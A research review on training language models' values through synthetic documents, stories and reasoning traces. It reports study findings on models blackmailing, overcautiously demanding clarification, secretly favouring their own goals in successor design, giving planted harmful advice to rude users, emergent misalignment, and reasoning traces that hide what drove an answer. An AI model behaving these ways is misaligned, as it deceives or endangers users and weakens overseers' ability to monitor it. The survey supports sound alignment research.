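In one experiment with synthetic documents, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with the constitution. The stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests, yet the model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without them. The comparison model wasn't given other text in place of the stories, so the experiment can't show whether other text about well-behaved AIs would have worked as well.

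Another experiment used about 12,000 stories that narrate a character's thoughts and feelings. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens each, or roughly 30 million in total. Their characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, many of them ordinary. The researchers wanted to show the reasons for an action, and thought narration could do this by describing how a character decides. Adding the stories to a set of constitution documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

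The largest mixtures had the clearest results. Training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the table because these models had received much less safety training and because it counts only blackmail. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens, which also included some fiction, reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25%, and adding more text kept helping up to 350 million tokens. So part of the benefit of adding 12,000 stories may have come simply from adding 30 million tokens.

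None of these experiments compares stories with documents of the same length that state the same principles. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories matter. They suspect that the attention to psychological health is important, but think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs may be enough. It is therefore unclear how much the narrated thoughts matter, if at all. This would be fairly easy to test by replacing the thoughts in the same 12,000 stories with more description.

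### Documents or chats

Format made a difference even when the content stayed the same. Kutasov and colleagues turned several sets of documents about Claude's values into chats. Claude wrote a question for each document, and the document, lightly reworded, became the answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer things about it than models trained on the chats. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

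The researchers' explanation is that models learn most of their facts from documents, and learn from chats mainly how to use those facts. A model trained on a chat in which the assistant states something unfamiliar might learn that the statement is true, or that the assistant makes things up.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used similar methods to train Gemini 3 Flash to have certain positive traits. Training on documents was much better than training on chats at teaching the model to name the traits. Training on chats changed its behaviour more reliably, improving its results on every safety test, while training on documents improved most of them. The early versions trained on documents could describe the traits but didn't consistently show them in conversation. A developer who wants a model to learn a reasoning habit may therefore need both formats, and the model's ability to describe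 the habit well isn't evidence that it has learned it.

The same team accidentally trained the model to raise false alarms. They used conversations in which an assistant reasonably asks for clarification of an unclear request, but the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The training data contained too few clear requests, so always asking fit the data as well as asking only when necessary. The team noticed a similar problem in the plots of their documents, where a character would often criticise something Gemini had done, then suddenly realise that Gemini had been right. They suspect that this taught the model a muddled lesson, and they now search training text for repeated patterns before using it. An author of reasoning stories would need to do the same, because thousands of model-written stories could easily share a plot that nobody intended.

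Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects of their documents lasted through further training. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that were ahead at the start stayed ahead. This was an easy test because the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents described. Later training that rewarded quick answers would be a harder test of a reasoning habit such as checking.

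The model's answers fitted the constitution to a different degree when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think". This gap remained after training on high-quality answers from the assistant, and was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what a character would say without fully treating that character as itself.

### A small share of the pretraining data

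In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models from scratch, which gave them more control over the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the text. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries. They described what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

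The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the remaining 1,503 tested whether the effect transferred. The last column covers only the first group and shows results after further training on conversations and preferences, with the model prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest.

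| Change to the training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Training on documents about good AIs had a large effect, much larger than that of removing text about AI, and it transferred to situations the documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues point out that their documents often show an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI never sees such examples. This is some reason to write stories in which the character starts with a wrong choice.

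The effect of bad examples is hard to predict, as the last row shows. After chat training, models that had read about bad AIs throughout pretraining misbehaved less often than models that had read no added documents (21% against 34%). When the researchers added these documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate after chat training was about 42%. They have no firm explanation for these results.

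The test is also quite simple. Guessing would produce 50% bad choices, so a small model's starting rate of 45% may mean that it had learned little about what an AI should do. If so, the documents could have worked mainly by supplying the expected answer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the same documents had little effect on a stronger model once it had trained on reasoning tasks.

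Tice and colleagues also tried two datasets made up entirely of stories, which did much worse than the mixed documents. One was public-domain fiction with a virtuous AI added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about an entity that follows a list of good principles. The story form may not be the reason for the worse results, because the datasets also differed in content. The mixed documents dealt with dilemmas like those in the test, but the stories usually didn't, and their virtuous character was often not the main one.

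The stories were also far longer than the mixed documents, which averaged about 740 tokens. The rewritten fiction averaged about 169,000 tokens per story and the other stories about 12,000. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the training went into plot and scenery, as one would expect when the training loss gives every word the same weight. Kutasov and colleagues' stories were much shorter and stayed closer to the character's decisions, which may be why they worked better. But this is only a guess, because the two studies used very different models and tests.

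### Showing a rule or describing it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closer to a matched comparison. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages under a charter of seven clauses. One clause says that a crew can't take a voyage if it has already completed three that week. They first trained models on synthetic documents about the whole charter, then on examples that required only five of the clauses.

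GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The researchers then replaced the documents that showed a dispatcher applying the two clauses with the same amount of text that only described dispatchers following them. The improvement shrank in both models.

Since the amount of text was the same, this is fairly good evidence that showing a rule in use teaches more than describing it, though not strong evidence, because the researchers trained only one model in most conditions. The demonstrations may also have had an advantage because they resembled the test, in which the model had to assign crews itself. The effects of the documents were fragile in general, since a small number of conflicting examples in later training could override them.

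A study of constitutional documents found, according to the University of Oxford, that including the constitution's content in the training text mattered more than how the researchers structured it. Changing the order of the material or adding deliberation generally made no lasting difference. If the same is true for conduct, the form of a reasoning story may also matter less than whether the norm appears in the training text at all.

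### A character described in its own words

Maiya and colleagues published the first open method for character training, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. The humorous persona, for instance, is "not afraid to gently tease". A larger model then answered questions in character, and the smaller model answered the same questions as itself. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the smaller model to favour the answers in character over its own. Leaving out some additions, the loss for each pair of answers is

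−log σ(0.1 × (*a* − *b*))

where *a* is how much training has raised the log probability of the answer in character, *b* is the same for the model's own answer, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between *a* and *b* counts, so a model can reduce this loss by making its old answers less likely without making the new ones more likely. Google DeepMind's team ran into this problem with Gemini. Maiya and colleagues added a term to the loss that directly rewards the answers in character.

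In the next stage, the trained model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, in response to requests such as one for a long biography covering its beliefs and values, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on this material made the character more stable. To test this, the researchers started each conversation with an out-of-character answer from the original model and asked the trained model to continue. They used a classifier to identify the persona from the reply. The classifier's score, where 1 means no errors, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

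This suggests that describing a character in many ways has some benefit beyond demonstrating it. But the models that wrote about themselves also had more training, and the researchers didn't give the others filler text of equal length. The researchers speculate that the texts the models wrote about themselves taught details that the constitution left out, and suggest testing this by varying the amount and source of the texts.

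Some of the personas resemble styles of reasoning. The mathematical one is precise and looks for patterns, and the impulsive one jumps to conclusions. A study of reasoning habits would test whether the first makes fewer mistakes than the second. Maiya and colleagues instead measured whether each persona was recognisable, and their method is meant to change the manner of an answer more than its content. They ran tests of ability on only three personas, two benevolent and one malicious, and report that only the malicious one did notably worse. However, on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Qwen's score fell with the benevolent personas too, from 54.7% to 47.9% with one and to 47.4% with the other.

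### Reasoning from written rules

Deliberative alignment is the approach that relies most on explicit rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it to train its o-series reasoning models. The researchers gave a model a request together with the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policies, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. They kept the good responses, removed the policies from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, so it had to recall the policies to predict the reasoning. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from another model that could see the policies.

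Each training example is therefore a worked example of applying a rule. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a user sends a coded message asking how to take website payments that the police can't trace. The model o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, identifies the code as an attempt to trick it, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that only sound dangerous. But o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning OpenAI's safety policies. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on the policies alone, or one trained on equally careful reasoning that never mentioned them.

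Later work found that a model can learn this way of reasoning without acting on it consistently. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reports training six models on reasoning traces from seven others. The six models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests. The researchers sampled eight answers to each request, and for many of the requests that had first led to an unsafe answer, more than half of the sampled answers were safe.

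The unsafe answers seemed to come from what the student had learned before this training, because its internal activity was more like the original model's when it gave them. Pathmanathan and Huang then chose, out of eight answers, the one that least resembled the original model. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test, but it also lowered the models' scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

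The choice of teacher model also affected the results, though safer teachers didn't always produce safer students. Training on traces from the smallest teacher, which had 1.5 billion parameters, cut a 14-billion-parameter student's general performance by about half. Training on reasoning stories written by a weak model could lower performance in a similar way, even if the stories' morals are sound.

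It isn't clear how elaborate the reasoning needs to be. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a study in which simple reasoning was enough to achieve comparable safety.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) examines whether cases work better than detailed rules. Prompting models with a detailed safety code made them less helpful every time, but only sometimes less harmful. Training them through reinforcement learning to reason with cases made them less harmful and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Because the first result comes from prompting and the second from training, they aren't a fair comparison of rules and cases. But they resemble Fong and colleagues' finding that people who had studied examples were less likely to raise a false alarm about a large sample than people who had learned only the rule.

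## Experiments on which story characters a model copies

The stories in the conduct experiments were mostly about AIs, whereas Nadia is human and her story doesn't describe how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* tests whether an assistant copies human characters anyway, and which ones it copies most. Its stories teach odd or harmful behaviour, not reasoning habits, so any conclusion about reasoning stories is an inference.

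The stories average 500 to 1,000 words and have little plot. Most show one person asking another for help. A model wrote each story's dialogue and then its narration.

### Bad advice after an insult

In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a helper gives advice. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until the other person insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In the other 5,900, everyone stays polite and the advice stays good.

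A second model then played users who asked about problems such as insulin doses, mortgages and a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. When the user became rude, the trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.9% for a version trained only on the polite stories. The trained assistant gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite.

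Some of these cases may have been attempts to appease an unhappy user, so the researchers also ran a stricter test with fixed messages. In one conversation, the user mentions an eight-month-old son, insults the assistant's writing, and asks whether to stir banana or honey, which can give infants botulism, into the boy's oatmeal. The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option in this test, while one trained on 2,000 did so between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the question. The 16% figure may therefore overstate what GPT-4.1 learned from 100 stories.

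Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seems to have learned more from the stories. After training on 100 sabotage stories, it recommended the dangerous option to rude users 3% to 22% of the time in the stricter test. But a version trained only on polite stories recommended it 13% of the time on one of the four questions.

The helper in these stories is pleasant and competent apart from one serious flaw, and GPT-4.1 copied the flaw. Stories about a careful reasoner with one bad habit, such as ignoring evidence from people who annoy her, might likewise teach a model both the care and the bad habit. More encouragingly, GPT-4.1 also learned when to misbehave. If models learn reasoning habits the same way, stories in which a character checks doubtful results but not obvious ones might produce fewer false alarms than stories in which she checks everything.

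### Preferences that nobody states

In the next experiment, a helper either assists someone with a spreadsheet or comforts someone after a loss. The advice is good in both cases, and only the narration suggests which task the helper prefers. Her fingers may settle easily on the keys, for example, or stop halfway through a word. The researchers used two other models to filter out stories in which the narrator stated the preference. They then trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of one kind and asked it to choose between pairs of tasks.

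| Narration in the training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column measures transfer, because neither of its tasks appeared in the stories. When the researchers used Latin and botany instead, the effect also weakened as topics became less similar to those in the stories. Models trained on stories about a helper who likes Latin chose Ancient Greek over zoology 84% of the time, compared with 28% for models trained on a helper who dislikes it. The same models chose codes and ciphers over mushrooms 70% and 50% of the time, respectively.

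The neutral stories were an important control because they also made GPT-4.1 much less likely to choose spreadsheets. Comparing the other stories only with the untrained model would therefore have been misleading. The test is narrow, since the model replied with a single letter and the researchers didn't check whether a model that had learned to avoid spreadsheets also did worse work on them.

Nadia never speaks, so all of her reasoning is in the narration. This experiment gives some reason to think that a model can learn from narrated thought as well as from speech. But the narration also conveyed feelings through gestures, such as a satisfied nod or a tightened grip, and a model can learn a preference without following an argument. For a better test with the same method, an experimenter could write one dialogue in which a helper gives sound advice, then narrate it once with the helper's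 reasons and once with only a description of the room.

### Rival characters

To find out which characters the assistant copies, the researchers combined two sets of 4,000 stories, each set about a different type of character. In half the stories in each set, somebody forbids something, and the character starts mentioning bees or crows for no reason. In one story, a man helps a colleague estimate how long a lemon-tahini bowl will keep. When she rules out using a contaminated dataset, he starts telling her how crows hide food. The researchers made the quirks silly so that an assistant showing one would almost certainly have learned it from the stories.

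Bees might be easier to learn than crows, so the researchers also trained models with the quirks swapped. Suppose the rate at which an assistant shows a quirk is the sum of the character's influence (*h* for a helpful character, *d* for a dismissive one) and the quirk's own ease (*b* for bees, *c* for crows). Averaged over both versions, the two characters' rates are

*h* + (*b* + *c*)/2 and *d* + (*b* + *c*)/2

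The difference is *h* − *d*, so the ease of the quirks cancels out.

Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. It also showed the helpful character's quirk more often than those of a sarcastic helper, a saboteur, a peer who works through the problem, and a polite person who asks for help. The gap was smallest with the polite person, at about 30% versus 20%. The paper uses the term "affinity effect" for this tendency to copy characters who resemble the assistant. GPT-4.1 showed the same effect but picked up both quirks less often.

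A careful reasoner written as cold or rude, as Sherlock Holmes often is, may therefore teach an assistant less. The dismissive character is weak evidence for this because he also avoids answering the question. The sarcastic helper is better evidence, since his advice is always correct and the assistant still copied him less. Nadia may have a different disadvantage, which is that she is shopping for herself. A version in which Ruth asks her which kettle to buy might teach an assistant more.

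The design measures which of two characters influences the model more when both are in the training text. It can't show how much a cold character would influence the model if the text had no friendlier character.

The assistant had learned both quirks. When the researchers told the same models to be sarcastic, the models favoured the sarcastic character's quirk. An instruction to be dismissive had a similar effect, while instructions to act as a saboteur or a peer mostly just made the helpful character's quirk rarer. In another version, the rival was helpful but sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. When the researchers asked for two of these features at once, his quirk became the more common one for every pair they tried. A reasoning habit might likewise weaken when a user asks the assistant to play somebody unlike the character it learned the habit from.

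The effect appears even without chat training. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on the stories as plain documents, then showed it sample conversations with either a polite assistant or a character named Fred, who would rather be watching television. The polite assistant resembled the helpful characters, and Fred more closely resembled the sarcastic and dismissive ones. But the transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining, so a developer who adds reasoning stories to a large training run might get a smaller effect than the one in these experiments.

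### Elite universities and moral beliefs

A helpful character and a dismissive one differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied a single detail. They wrote stories that left the name of a university blank, usually on the helper's mug or sweatshirt, and filled it in afterward. Half the helpers got an elite university such as Yale or Cambridge, and the rest got a university such as Wichita State. GPT-4.1 showed the elite-university helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%.

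The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The elite characters had more influence in all six comparisons, across different quirks and amounts of narration, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. With one choice of training settings, Kimi-K2.6 showed no clear difference.

The researchers don't know why the university matters. The assistant may resemble people from that university because it is an expert on many technical subjects, or earlier training may have worked better when the model represented the assistant as one of them. They note that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have studied. An incidental detail about a character could therefore affect how much a model learns from that character, and the story's author would have trouble predicting this by talking to the assistant.

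The same method also changed the model's moral beliefs. In each story, one character argues either that future generations deserve as much weight as people alive today or that people alive today should come first. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, half making each argument, and varied only which side's characters were linked to elite universities. They then asked it open questions and had it choose between two charities at a time.

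| Training | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility made little difference to whether a model believed a fact, which is some evidence against the possibility that models simply trust prestigious sources. However, their documents didn't set two positions against each other.

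The second row of the table may matter more to authors. Even with equal numbers of stories on each side and universities assigned at random, training raised the charity choice from 16% to 69%, a larger shift than any change of universities produced. Giving both sides of a question equal space evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's judgement will stay the same.

The original GPT-4.1 often answered the open questions by presenting both sides or combining them, but after training it nearly always took a side, whichever stories it had read. This side effect is the closest thing in the paper to a change in reasoning habits. The model may have copied the characters' certainty, because the researchers had discarded every dialogue in which the character making the case hedged or conceded a point. However, other kinds of stories might have had the same effect, and some of the questions did ask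 for a clear opinion. A fair test would compare these stories with otherwise similar ones in which people sometimes concede. Until that is done, people who write reasoning stories have some reason to worry that characters who argue well but never change their minds will make a model less willing to call a question open.

### More than matching words

A model could show some of these quirks by learning that certain words often follow others, such as "crow" after "don't". The researchers give four reasons to think that the model learned more than word patterns. Harmful advice about a circuit breaker shares few words with harmful advice about a holiday, so the model must have learned something more general than a phrase. No character in the spreadsheet stories says which task she prefers, yet the trained model stated a preference. In the rival stories, the same prohibition leads to bees for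 one character and crows for another, so a pattern of words alone wouldn't make the result depend on which character the assistant resembles. And the prohibition never came at the start of a story's dialogue, but it still set off the quirk, though less often, when a user included it in the first message.

Their explanation is that the model's internal state just after an insult in a chat is similar enough to its state after one in a story for the behavior to carry over. The characters' earlier behavior seems to affect this similarity a good deal. Whether they are human may matter less, because stories about AIs didn't transfer significantly better in preliminary experiments. If this holds up, making a human character like Nadia an AI wouldn't help much.

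This explanation partly conflicts with the persona account, in which training selects among characters the model learned in pretraining. Presumably few characters in the pretraining text talk about bees whenever somebody forbids something. The models seem to have attached a new behaviour to a kind of character they had already learned. That would help in teaching a reasoning habit that few existing characters show.

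Some of the internal components that language models use for stories appear to be specialised. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for components that are more active in texts with prominent characters, a clear order of events and a vivid setting. One such component in a Llama model responds to descriptions of personal growth and emotional experience. Switching off these components made the models worse at predicting stories in particular. It also made them worse at choosing the right ending for a story, without a comparable loss on science questions.

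If a model stored a reasoning habit only in components like these, the habit might never affect its answer to a question about a tax return. But the quirks in *Story Imprinting* did appear in ordinary chats, so what a model learns from stories can carry over to other settings. The evidence about characters specifically is also limited, because the automatic descriptions of many of the components mention only punctuation and grammar.

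### Broad changes from narrow training

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can change its behavior on many other subjects. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AIs should enslave humans.

The apparent reason for a behaviour affects how far it spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. It also found that examples from four unrelated subjects drew on a shared part of the model's internal activity that existed before the training. Blocking that part during training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, while spreading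 a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misbehaviour worse. Good habits might spread for similar reasons. If so, it would help if Nadia checked the survey because she wants to know the answer, not to impress Ruth, and if the stories covered many subjects besides kettles.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training can make a model's whole range of characters poorer and less distinct, in addition to shifting the assistant towards a worse character.

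The closest parallel to the affinity effect comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small models to show a behaviour under one instruction, such as one to act playful, and then tested the models under others. One of the four behaviours was mentioning goblins, and another was reasoning more briefly. They measured how narrowly a behaviour had spread as

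Δ = *B*(training instruction) − average *B*(other instructions)

where *B* is how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under the instruction used in training and 30% under others (invented numbers), Δ is 60 percentage points.

Across 120 trained models, behaviours tended to spread more widely when the training instruction produced a persona close to the model's default one. Distance from the default correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether closeness was the cause, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model's playful persona to answer as the default persona would. When they then taught the playful persona to flatter users, Δ was 5.6, compared with 26.0 without the first step. For goblins, the first step reduced Δ only from 61.9 to 51.3. A developer who wants a reasoning habit to spread might therefore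 do best to teach it through a character or context close to the assistant's usual one.

Stories written by people may have less influence than stories written by a model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web pages for text that activated the parts of a model linked to misbehaviour, and found many descriptions of villains and domination. Training on versions of these human-written pages that kept their original content and tone produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and at that rate about a third of all answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a model wrote, inspired by the same pages, raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with 5% of answers incoherent.

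The stories in *Story Imprinting* were also written by models, so training an assistant on good detective novels may not have the same effect as training it on thousands of short synthetic stories. But Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the models' phrasing caused the difference, and blog posts and fan pages about villains are a poor substitute for well-written fiction.

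Developers could also miss an unintended lesson if they rely on general tests. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the harmful examples, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid the misbehaviour on general tests, but it still appeared when prompts resembled the training text. A model trained on stories of stubborn arguers could similarly seem open-minded in most conversations but stop conceding points once a user starts a debate.

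## Whether trained models use the habits they display

The experiments described so far changed a model's training and measured the result. Other researchers have studied models that were already trained, which often write long passages of checking and doubt, to find out what those passages do.

### Second thoughts that rarely change the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each model. They used another model to mark every line that gave an answer, so they could follow the answer from one attempt to the next. People who reviewed 100 of the solutions agreed with 94% of the marks.

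When the models kept reasoning after giving an answer, they reached the same answer again more than 90% of the time. Usually, less than 2% of these rechecks corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of each model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what a careful person would do.

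These figures make the checking look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right and needed no change. The share of wrong first answers that the models corrected is a more informative measure, and some of the paper's results allow a rough estimate of it. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% on five tests with no limit on its thinking, and 80.9% when the researchers stopped it after its first answer. The extra thinking therefore removed 3.8 of 19.1 percentage points of error, or about a fifth. It removed more than half of the errors on the easiest test and about a sixth on the hardest. Some of the loss from stopping early may be due to the small model that decided when to stop, which could mistake an intermediate result for an answer.

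The method also misses any checking a model does before its first answer. If a model multiplies 347 by 28 halfway through a problem and checks the product, Kang and colleagues count the check as ordinary reasoning.

They then tested how training on second thoughts affects a model. They took traces in which the writer reached the right answer many times, and cut them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each version of the data had 28 million tokens, so the version with six answers covered about half as many problems as the version with one. Two small models trained on six answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than the same models trained on one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

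In another experiment, the researchers varied how many of the traces contained a corrected mistake, from none to all, while keeping the same 6,000 problems. This made no consistent difference to the models' accuracy or to how often they corrected their own mistakes. So a model trained on Nadia's story might become more likely to choose the right kettle at the start without becoming more likely to put the wrong one back. But the experiment only compared traces that correct an answer with traces that confirm one, and did not test training on traces without any checking.

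Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces helped because they showed several ways of solving the same problem. The models did not write more before their first answer, which is some evidence that they had learned better methods rather than just checking more at that stage. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later thinking grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

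Outside mathematics, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested whether a model repeats the same kind of mistake after reflecting on it in an open-ended task, and reports systematic failures.

### Whether a trace gives the real reasons

A trace can also contain sound reasoning that had little effect on the answer. Suppose Nadia buys the Arden because her cousin sells them, and then justifies the choice with the survey. Her argument is good, but she would have bought the Arden even if the survey had favoured the Brook. Researchers call a trace faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer.

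In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. In many of their tests, the trace did so less than 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

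Planted hints are unusual, so this experiment might exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without hints and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Here too, reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

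Researchers can also cut the trace short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it probably wasn't relying on that step. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study in the review found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. Training on reasoning therefore seems to make traces reflect a model's actual reasons more accurately, though it is hard to say in general by how much.

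A model may also mention an influence in its reasoning trace but leave it out of the answer the user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in models whose traces can be inspected.

Traces may be becoming less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that problems are harder to detect from the traces of GPT-6 Astra than from those of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a weaker model writes no check, it probably didn't do one, but a stronger model may have checked without writing it down. Counting checks in traces will therefore underestimate the habit in some models and overestimate it in models that write checks without using them. A safer way to measure reasoning habits is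 to change the evidence in a problem and see whether the answer changes as it should.

### Confidence that fits the evidence

A check that doesn't change a model's answer can still be useful if it changes the model's confidence. When Nadia looked up how the surveyors had chosen the owners and found no problem, she had more reason to trust the result. So the next question is whether models trained to reason are also better calibrated.

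The calibration error that Damani and colleagues measured is a sum over groups of answers with similar stated confidence:

error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident in 80 of its answers, of which 60 (75%) are right, and 65% confident in the other 20, of which 13 (65%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. Another model might get the same 73 answers right and state 73% confidence every time. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. So researchers also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

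*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On one set of trivia questions, an ordinary Qwen model and a version trained on reasoning traces both got about 72% right, but the ordinary model's calibration error was 0.129 and the trained version's was 0.042. The ordinary model stated about 85% or 95% confidence in more than four-fifths of its answers.

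To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers removed different parts from the second model's traces and had it answer again. These are the results for the trivia questions:

| Trace | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer more confident than wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the assessment of confidence at the end | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
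| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking left accuracy almost unchanged but made calibration nearly four times worse. This fits well with Kang and colleagues' results. Reconsidering an answer seldom changes it, but can help the model judge how far to trust it. The explicit discussion of confidence at the end made much less difference than the earlier exploration of the question.

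The third row shows that phrases of doubt had a more limited effect. Without them, the model became overconfident but was better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. A trace without alternatives also reads like a confident argument, so the model may have based its stated confidence partly on the tone of the text. Even so, the experiment shows that the stated confidence depended on what the trace contained.

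The most direct evidence on learning from examples comes from Yoon and colleagues, who put three sample traces from a reasoning model into the prompts of three ordinary models. All three became better calibrated. GLM-4's calibration error on the trivia questions fell from 0.150 to 0.029, though the other two models improved much less. Because the traces showed careful thinking about a question, this is evidence that models can pick up a way of reasoning from a few examples. But the examples were still in the prompt when the models answered, so the result doesn't show that the models would reason this way without them, as they would if it were a habit.

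### Questions that have no answer

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will decline a question it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions. Some had false premises, some had no known answer, and some left out a necessary fact. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response points this out or asks for the weight.

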